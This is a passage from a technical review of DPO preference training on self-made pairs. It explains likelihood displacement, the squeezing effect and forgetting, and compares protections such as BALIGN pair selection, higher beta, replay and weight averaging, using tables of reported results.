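A wider gap between the easiest and hardest problems does not establish their claim that the DPO gain came at the expense of harder problems. If accuracy rose from 40% to 60% on the easiest level and from 10% to 12% on the hardest, the gap as a fraction of accuracy on the easiest level would grow from 0.75 to 0.80, even though both had improved. Showing a loss would require the separate accuracy at each level.

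Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Better, Faster*, give a plausible reason why easy questions benefit more. They had Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters write ten solutions to each of about 8,300 medical questions, again with an answer key. More than 500 questions got no correct solution even from the largest model, and most of the usable solutions were to easy questions. The usual preference-learning version of this training pairs each correct solution with a random wrong one, so a question with nine correct solutions produces nine pairs and a question with one produces only one. Yuan and colleagues avoided this particular imbalance by keeping at most one pair per prompt.

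Zhong and colleagues found that ordinary self-improvement often fell short on complex reasoning and could make a model worse. Their method recovers correct solutions to hard questions from failed attempts by cutting off the reasoning where it first reaches the right answer. It also removes repetitive solutions. They report average gains of up to 10.9% and up to 42.4% less computation when the model answers. The method needs the answer key at both the recovery and selection stages, so a model judging its own answers could not simply replace the key.

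### The studies side by side

Only the first and fourth rows of this table describe training in which the model labelled its own pairs without an answer key or object labels. The fourth row has no figures for general ability, so the most direct measurement comes from the 2024 study.

| Study | Who judged | Targeted change | Change elsewhere | Missing from the main results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues, Llama 2 70B | The model itself | Win rate from 9.9% to 20.4% | Seven of nine benchmarks fell; MMLU held | Safety, calibration |
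| Wang and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5 7B | The model, with a reference answer | Captions with invented objects from 50.8% to 40.9% | All nine broader image tests rose, some by very little | Language-only tasks |
| Chen and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5 13B | The model, with the dataset's object labels | Captions with invented objects from 44.8% to 5.4% | Fewer real objects mentioned; MM-Vet fell by 1.1 points | Language-only tasks |
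| *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, four models | The model itself | Safe answers rose for three models and collapsed for one | No figures | Tasks other than the one in training |
| Sick and colleagues, Gemma 4 E2B, three subjects | No preference pairs; the model checked its own answers | MMLU from 37.5% to 48.4% | ARC-Challenge rose by 6.2 points; MATH-500 fell by 4.9 | Open-ended writing, safety |
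| Wu and colleagues, Mistral-7B with DPO | An answer key | GSM8K from 61.8% to 71.0% | Diversity fell; algebra improved, mostly on easier problems | Transfer beyond algebra |

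## Why other abilities suffer and what protects them

Training a model on preference pairs about harmlessness can make it worse at arithmetic, even though the pairs contain no arithmetic, because the model uses the same weights for both. The amount of damage depends on how far and in which direction the training moves the model from its starting point.

### How DPO can succeed while both answers become less probable

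The DPO loss compares the two answers only with each other, so it doesn't measure what happens to any other answer. Suppose a model gives the chosen and rejected answers a probability of 10% each, and all other answers the remaining 80%. The table shows two possible results of training, with β at 0.1.

| | Chosen | Rejected | Everything else | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 10% | 80% | 0 | 0.693 |
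| Result A | 50% | 1% | 49% | 0.39 | 0.517 |
| Result B | 5% | 0.1% | 94.9% | 0.39 | 0.517 |

Both results make the chosen answer 50 times as probable as the rejected one, so the loss is the same. But in result B, the chosen answer has lost half its probability, and the model nearly always writes an answer that was never judged.

Researchers call this likelihood displacement. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MaPPO*, print a real case. The prompt asks how many minutes a printer needs for 200 pages at 17 pages a minute. Both answers divide, get 11.76 and round to 12, and an external reward model scored them 0.95 and 0.91 out of 1. These are their log-probabilities:

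| | Chosen | Rejected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | −14.3 | −43.4 | 29.1 |
| After DPO | −121.5 | −443.2 | 321.7 |

By the measure DPO uses, the training went extremely well. But the probability of the chosen answer, which was correct, fell from about one in 1.6 million to less than one in 10⁵². (Any exact wording of a long answer is improbable, so the first figure is unremarkable.)

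The harm depends on where the lost probability goes. If it goes to a rewording of the chosen answer, nobody will notice. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) found that it can also go to answers with the opposite meaning, so that training a model to refuse unsafe requests makes it less likely to refuse them. This tends to happen when the two answers in a pair are similar, because lowering the probability of one then also lowers the probability of the other. In the paper's experiments, removing the pairs whose answers were most similar, as measured from the model's internal representations, prevented the failure.

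DPO also tends to make the chosen answer less probable when the two answers are close in quality. Lan and colleagues found that this happened in 78% of held-out pairs whose reward scores differed by at most 0.1, compared with 6.5% of those whose scores differed by more than 0.5.

Self-made pairs are therefore at some risk. Two answers sampled from the same prompt are often similar. In the self-rewarding loop that Wang, Wang and colleagues studied, the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers shrank from round to round.

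### What happens when training pushes an answer down

DPO gets most of its margin by suppressing rejected answers, as it did in Ye Yuan's experiment. Yang, Jia and colleagues (2025) argue in *Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization for Large Language Models* that this happens because a probability cannot rise above 1 but can fall almost without limit.

The arithmetic of a single token shows what suppression does to everything else. If $p_j$ is the probability of token $j$ and $z_j$ its logit, then

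$$\frac{\partial \log p_l}{\partial z_j} = \mathbf{1}[j=l] - p_j.$$

A step of size $\eta$ that makes token $l$ less probable lowers the logit of $l$ by $\eta(1-p_l)$ and raises the logit of every other token $j$ by $\eta p_j$. The most probable of the other tokens therefore gets the largest increase. The table shows one large step, with $\eta = 2$, for each of two rejected tokens.

| Next token | Before | After rejecting D | After rejecting A |
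|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 87.4% | 48.0% |
| B | 20% | 9.2% | 37.3% |
| C | 9% | 3.3% | 13.5% |
| D | 1% | 0.04% | 1.3% |

Rejecting D, which the model hardly ever wrote, frees only one percentage point of probability, but it also moves more than half the probability of B and C to A, even though no label marked B or C as bad. Researchers call this concentration the squeezing effect, and Yuan credits Ren and Sutherland with demonstrating it for DPO. Rejecting A, the model's usual choice, spreads probability over the alternatives. Pushing down improbable text therefore teaches a preference poorly and makes the model narrower.

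Yang and colleagues blame excessive suppression for long, repetitive answers and forgotten knowledge. In one of their examples, a model trained with DPO suggested that the probability of an event could exceed 1.

### Long answers and unusual ones

Length distorts the training signal because an answer's log-ratio is a sum over its tokens. Kim and colleagues, whose data-selection method appears below, split the difference between the two log-ratios into two parts:

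$$h(y_w) - h(y_l) = \bar r\,\big(|y_w| - |y_l|\big) + (\bar r_w - \bar r_l)\,\bar\ell.$$

Here $\bar r_w$ and $\bar r_l$ are the average log-ratios per token in the chosen and rejected answers, $\bar r$ is the mean of the two, and $\bar\ell$ is the mean length. Only the second part reflects a preference between the two kinds of text.

Suppose the chosen answer has 300 tokens and the rejected one 100, and training raises the log-ratio of every token in both by 0.02. The difference between the two answers' total log-ratios then grows by 6 − 2 = 4, although the model has learned no preference. If the lengths are swapped, the difference also grows by 4 when training lowers every token's log-ratio by 0.02, which makes both answers less probable. A length rule that often picks much shorter chosen answers could therefore itself cause displacement.

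Unusual answers force larger changes because the gradient is larger for improbable tokens. In the formula for a single token, the gradient on the token's own logit is $1-p$, which is 0.05 for a token the model already gives 95% and 0.99 for one it gives 1%. An answer full of improbable tokens therefore produces large gradients at almost every position, as the human-written refusals in the *Index SLM Technical Report* may have done.

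### Why a model forgets less when it learns from its own answers

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use. They compared supervised fine-tuning on answers from an outside source with reinforcement learning, which samples answers from the current model and rewards the correct ones. They trained models with many settings for each method so that they could compare forgetting at equal success on the new task. Reinforcement learning left scores on six benchmarks of other abilities almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning lowered them, most steeply after training on mathematics.

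Of the measurements they then tried, the best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the starting model and the trained one, measured on prompts from the new task. In a small image-classification experiment, KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for 34% to 58%. For language models, KL divergence accounted for 71%. The image task had many equally correct sets of labels, and the researchers could calculate which set was closest to the network's existing outputs. Fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so staying close to the starting model protects against forgetting, whichever algorithm is used.

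In one of the study's comparisons, the researchers trained a model on preference pairs for the chemistry questions using SimPO, a relative of DPO that uses no reference model. The correct answers came from the fine-tuning data and the wrong ones from another model. The trained model forgot roughly as much as it did with ordinary fine-tuning, whereas it forgot little with reinforcement learning, with or without a penalty for wrong answers. A preference loss alone evidently doesn't prevent forgetting when the answers don't come from the model being trained.

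Training a model on its own correct answers keeps it close to its original distribution. Suppose a model answers a question wrongly 60% of the time and otherwise gives one of three correct answers, with probabilities of 30%, 8% and 2%. Keeping only its correct samples gives a distribution of 75%, 20% and 5%, whose KL divergence from the original is log(1/0.4), or 0.92. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that no other distribution that is always correct lies closer. If an outside dataset contains only the rarest of the three answers, a model that learns to match it is also always correct, but its divergence is log(1/0.02), or 3.91, which is more than four times as large.

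Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached a similar conclusion with Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. (This is a different Chen from the two who led the studies described earlier.) They trained on one task at a time and measured the average loss in performance on the others, which included competition mathematics and two safety tests. The fine-tuning data came from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Changes are in percentage points, and a negative loss is an improvement.

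| Model and target task | Fine-tuning: gain | Fine-tuning: loss elsewhere | Reinforcement learning: gain | Reinforcement learning: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
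| Qwen 2.5 7B, knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Models fine-tuned on their own correct answers, sampled once before training, still forgot a great deal. Sampling new answers at the start of each epoch reduced the forgetting to little or none. The answers apparently need to come from a recent version of the model, but they don't need to be resampled at every step.

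The KL penalty usually included in reinforcement learning does not seem to be the main thing protecting the model. Chen and colleagues removed it and got much the same balance of gain and loss, except when they trained Llama to follow instructions. They also report that distance from the starting model did not always predict forgetting in their experiments. The two studies agree about on-policy data but disagree about how fully KL divergence explains its effect.

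### What this means for self-made pairs

Pairs the model generates itself should share some of this advantage. The model could already write both answers, so training mainly has to shift probability between them. The rejected answers also consist largely of tokens the model finds probable, and suppressing those spreads probability more evenly than suppressing improbable text does. Procedures that sample new answers in each round also resemble the schedule that worked for Chen and colleagues.

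But neither study trained a model with DPO on its own pairs, and the direct evidence is less encouraging. The self-rewarding models sampled new answers in each round, yet their scores still fell on most benchmarks. In *CROCO*, DPO worked about the same on average whether or not the answers were the model's own. Lan and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write eight answers to each prompt, then paired the ones an external reward model judged best and worst. DPO on these pairs lowered the model's GSM8K score from 81.7% to 71.3%, while its scores on five other benchmarks hardly changed. Sampling again in three stages raised the GSM8K score only to 73.2%.

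A wrong self-label removes part of whatever advantage remains. If a model answers a question correctly 90% of the time, the nearest model that always answers it correctly is log(1/0.9), or 0.11, away. The nearest one that always answers it wrongly is log(1/0.1), or 2.30, away. A wrong label on such a question therefore pushes the model away from its usual correct answer and towards a target about 22 times as far away as the correct one. DPO stops well short of either extreme, but the asymmetry also holds for smaller movements. If the model usually answers a question wrongly, a wrong label requires little movement and reinforces the mistake.

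Bad labels also reduce the gain for which the developer risks the model's other abilities. With their usual reward model, Lan and colleagues raised Qwen's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 27.0% to 33.8% over three stages of DPO. With a reward model from near the bottom of a public ranking, it reached only 27.8%. Llama-3-8B started at 10.9% and reached 29.5% with the usual reward model, but only 11.2% with the low-ranked one. A third reward model raised Llama to only 12.7%, so a reward model can be unsuitable for reasons other than a low ranking. The researchers give no general-ability scores for these runs.

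### Choosing pairs that do less damage

A developer can remove the riskiest pairs before training. BALIGN, which Kim and colleagues published in August 2026, gives each pair three risk scores:

- **Reference margin.** This is the average log-probability per token of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one, under the reference model. A large positive margin means that the model already prefers the chosen answer and has little to learn. A large negative one means that training has to overturn a strong existing preference. For Llama, the score counts positive margins three times as heavily as negative ones.
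- **Length difference.** The score rises with the difference in tokens between the two answers, for the reasons given above.
- **Word overlap.** TF-IDF, a standard way of weighting words by how distinctive they are, measures how closely the prompt and chosen answer resemble text from general-ability datasets. The researchers expect overlapping text to interfere with what the model has already learned.

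To test each score, they sorted a dataset of human preferences into five equal groups by risk and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct separately on each group. The first two columns of figures show the loss of general ability, averaged over five benchmarks. The last column shows the preference gain, the increase in the share of held-out pairs where the model gives the chosen answer the higher probability.

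| Risk group | Loss, sorted by reference margin | Loss, sorted by length difference | Preference gain, sorted by word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.08 | 0.38 | 3.80 |
| Second | 0.37 | 0.82 | 3.93 |
| Third | 0.52 | 1.77 | 3.42 |
| Fourth | 0.84 | 1.35 | 2.61 |
| Highest | 3.48 | 2.19 | 1.67 |

The reference margin shows the clearest pattern, and the riskiest fifth of pairs causes most of the damage to general ability. Word overlap had no consistent effect on general ability, which is odd if overlap causes interference, but the model learned the preference less well from pairs with high overlap.

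BALIGN rescales each score to run from 0 to 1, adds them with an adjustable weight on word overlap, and keeps the 5% of pairs with the lowest totals. Computing the scores takes at most one pass of the reference model over the data. The next table compares this selection with all the pairs and a random 5%.

| Model and preference | Loss, all pairs | Loss, random 5% | Loss, BALIGN | Gain, all pairs | Gain, random 5% | Gain, BALIGN |
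|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, harmlessness | 5.42 | 1.08 | 0.93 | 8.67 | 7.00 | 10.82 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, helpfulness | 5.35 | 2.09 | 0.86 | 3.76 | 3.16 | 4.61 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, harmlessness | 1.49 | 0.70 | 0.13 | 8.06 | 3.46 | 8.37 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, helpfulness | 2.31 | 1.13 | 0.38 | 3.33 | 1.92 | 3.39 |

In all four cases, BALIGN lost less general ability and gained more preference accuracy than training on every pair. When Llama was trained on harmlessness, a random 5% of the pairs achieved 97% of BALIGN's reduction in lost ability. At the researchers' settings, all 42,537 harmlessness pairs take about 1,000 updates and 5% of them take about 50, so much of the protection may come from training less. BALIGN's choice of pairs made a clearer difference to preference accuracy, which rose 10.82 points, compared with 7.00 for random selection.

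That gain is also limited because it measures only which of two existing answers the model assigns a higher probability. A model can improve on this measure while both answers become less probable, and nobody judged what the trained models wrote. With 2,312 test pairs, the 2.15-point advantage over training on everything is about one and a half standard errors if the two results are treated as independent. Llama's IFEval score also fell by about 2 points with BALIGN in both experiments.

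The length score seems to reduce the loss from harmlessness training a good deal. Without it, the loss rose from 0.93 to 2.59 points for Llama and from 0.13 to 1.33 for Qwen.

People labelled all of these pairs, and other models wrote the answers, so applying BALIGN to self-labelled pairs is an inference. The reference margin and the length difference are just as easy to calculate for self-made pairs, but they may vary less when both answers come from the same model, leaving the filter less to remove. None of the scores detects a wrong label. A small reference margin can also mean that the two answers are nearly the same, the situation *Unintentional Unalignment* warns about. A developer who uses BALIGN on self-made pairs should therefore remove near-duplicates first.

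### Other protections and what they cost

**Raising β** keeps the model closer to the reference model, but may do so by preventing the model from learning. Qu, Han and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3-8B with five values of β and otherwise identical settings in *LSC-DPO*. Before DPO, the model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 6.8%.

| β | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
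| Win rate after DPO | 19.2% | 10.4% | 8.7% | 8.3% | 6.6% |

At the highest β, the training produced no improvement. Yang and colleagues also found that raising β to 0.3 lowered the win rate, from 9.7% to 8.1% for a Mistral model and from 8.0% to 4.7% for Llama 2 13B. The best β depends on the learning rate and the data, so these figures suggest the direction of the effect but not which value to use.

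**Changing the loss or restricting the weights** has had mixed results. In another experiment, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on eight common-sense tasks, then trained it on instructions and preference pairs, and retested it on the original tasks.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Average on the eight old tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Common-sense tasks only | 3.4% | 85.0% |
| DPO | 11.6% | 83.8% |
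| DPO with LoRA adapters | 9.4% | 85.0% |
| IPO, which sets a target for the margin | 7.6% | 85.1% |
| DPOP, which penalises a fall in the chosen answer's probability | 9.4% | 81.4% |
| SimPO | 12.7% | 70.5% |
| RoPO, the researchers' own method | 13.7% | 85.4% |

The adapters avoided the small loss that DPO caused but gave up about a quarter of DPO's gain, and IPO gave up about half. (This IPO is not the Implicit Preference Optimization described earlier.) RoPO, which rotates a model's weights while keeping the angles between them fixed, did best on both measures, though it led the adapters by only 0.4 points on the old tasks. SimPO's collapse may partly reflect a failure to answer in the required form, since it scored 33.6% on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions on which guessing would give about 50%.

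Using adapters does not guarantee that a model keeps its other abilities. Ye Yuan's adapters were very small, and performance on the routing task still fell badly. This fits the finding by Shenfeld and colleagues that the size of weight changes predicts forgetting poorly, since a small change to certain weights can greatly alter a model's outputs.

**Adding a likelihood term** is the most direct answer to displacement. The loss becomes

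$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} - \lambda\,\frac{1}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x),$$

so the model is also rewarded for keeping the chosen answer probable. Yuan's training included this term, with its weight $\lambda$ set to 0.5, and it did not save the routing task either. Without a run that omits the term, nobody knows how much worse the result would have been. DPOP, which has a similar aim, ended up lower on the old tasks than plain DPO. With self-labels the term has a further drawback, because it raises the probability of every chosen answer, including those the self-critic chose wrongly.

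**Weakening the push on near-ties** looks more promising. Lan and colleagues multiply the rejected answer's log-ratio by the difference between the two reward scores, $\Delta_r$, which lies between 0 and 1:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MaPPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,h(y_w) - \Delta_r\,\beta\,h(y_l)\big).$$

For the printer question, $\Delta_r$ is 0.04, so that pair barely lowers the rejected answer's probability during training. After training on the whole dataset, the chosen answer's log-probability was −10.4, slightly higher than at the start. Qwen2.5-7B trained this way scored 80.1% on GSM8K, compared with 71.3% after DPO, and its AlpacaEval 2 win rate was 38.2%, compared with 32.0%. The method adds no training time if the scores already exist, but the differences between scores must be meaningful. The experiments used scores from an external reward model. A self-critic that gives almost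 every answer a 4 would supply very poor weights.

**Replaying general data** means mixing examples of other tasks into the training. The best evidence is still InstructGPT, where mixing in pretraining text undid much of the loss in other abilities with little reduction in preference ratings. InstructGPT used reinforcement learning on human preferences, so applying this result to self-labelled DPO is another inference. Replay adds computation to each batch. A model that judges its own answers should also replay judging examples with trusted labels, because it could lose its ability to judge too.

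A variant that needs no correct answers penalizes the model when its responses diverge from those of the initial model. *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (2025), which trains a model to act as an agent, applies this penalty on prompts that cover skills the procedure relies on but never trains.

**Stopping early** is easy but needs the right test for when to stop. In *Natural Language Actor-Critic*, the model in every run eventually lost the ability to follow the supporting instructions and its score fell to zero, so the researchers stopped training before the problem became noticeable. SIMA's larger model also did better with less training. Stopping early is harder to apply to Yuan's routing task because most of the damage came in the first part of training, so a copy saved halfway could have been as bad as the final one in some respects.

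**Averaging weights** with the starting model takes almost no computation:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{avg}} = (1-a)\,\theta_{\mathrm{start}} + a\,\theta_{\mathrm{trained}}.$$

With a merged LoRA adapter, this means multiplying the learned correction by $a$. A developer can try several values of $a$ in an afternoon without retraining, but each value needs its own test because a model's behaviour does not change in proportion to its weights. Kim and colleagues list model merging among the existing remedies, but note that most work on these remedies concerns supervised fine-tuning. They did not compare model merging with BALIGN.

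Some models don't need these protections. Qu and colleagues found that ordinary DPO raised the average of six general benchmarks from 62.2% to 65.7% for Llama-3-8B and from 72.6% to 74.1% for Qwen3-8B. Their starting models had received only light instruction training, and the Llama model scored 49.2% on GSM8K. The Llama model that lost 5.4 points in the BALIGN experiments was a finished assistant that scored 84.9%. A finished assistant probably has more ability to lose, although the two studies also used different preference pairs.

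### An order in which to try them

1. Run plain DPO once on a small random sample of the pairs, with adapters if memory is short, and save copies from early in training. Test general ability on every copy. If one has the targeted gain without an unacceptable loss, stop there.
2. If there is a loss, clean the pairs. Remove near-duplicates and near-ties, then the pairs with the largest length differences and reference margins. Compare the result with a random selection of the same size.
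3. For further training, sample new answers from the current model instead of reusing old ones, and keep the judge frozen so that new answers do not bring worse labels.
4. Log the average log-probabilities of chosen and rejected answers separately. If those of the chosen answers fall, reduce the push on near-ties where the scores are reliable, or add a small likelihood term.
5. If particular abilities still suffer, replay examples of them, along with judging examples.
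6. Average the trained weights with the starting ones, and choose $a$ on questions that are not part of the final test.
7. Raise β last, and measure the targeted skill each time, because the lost ability may come back only as the new skill disappears.
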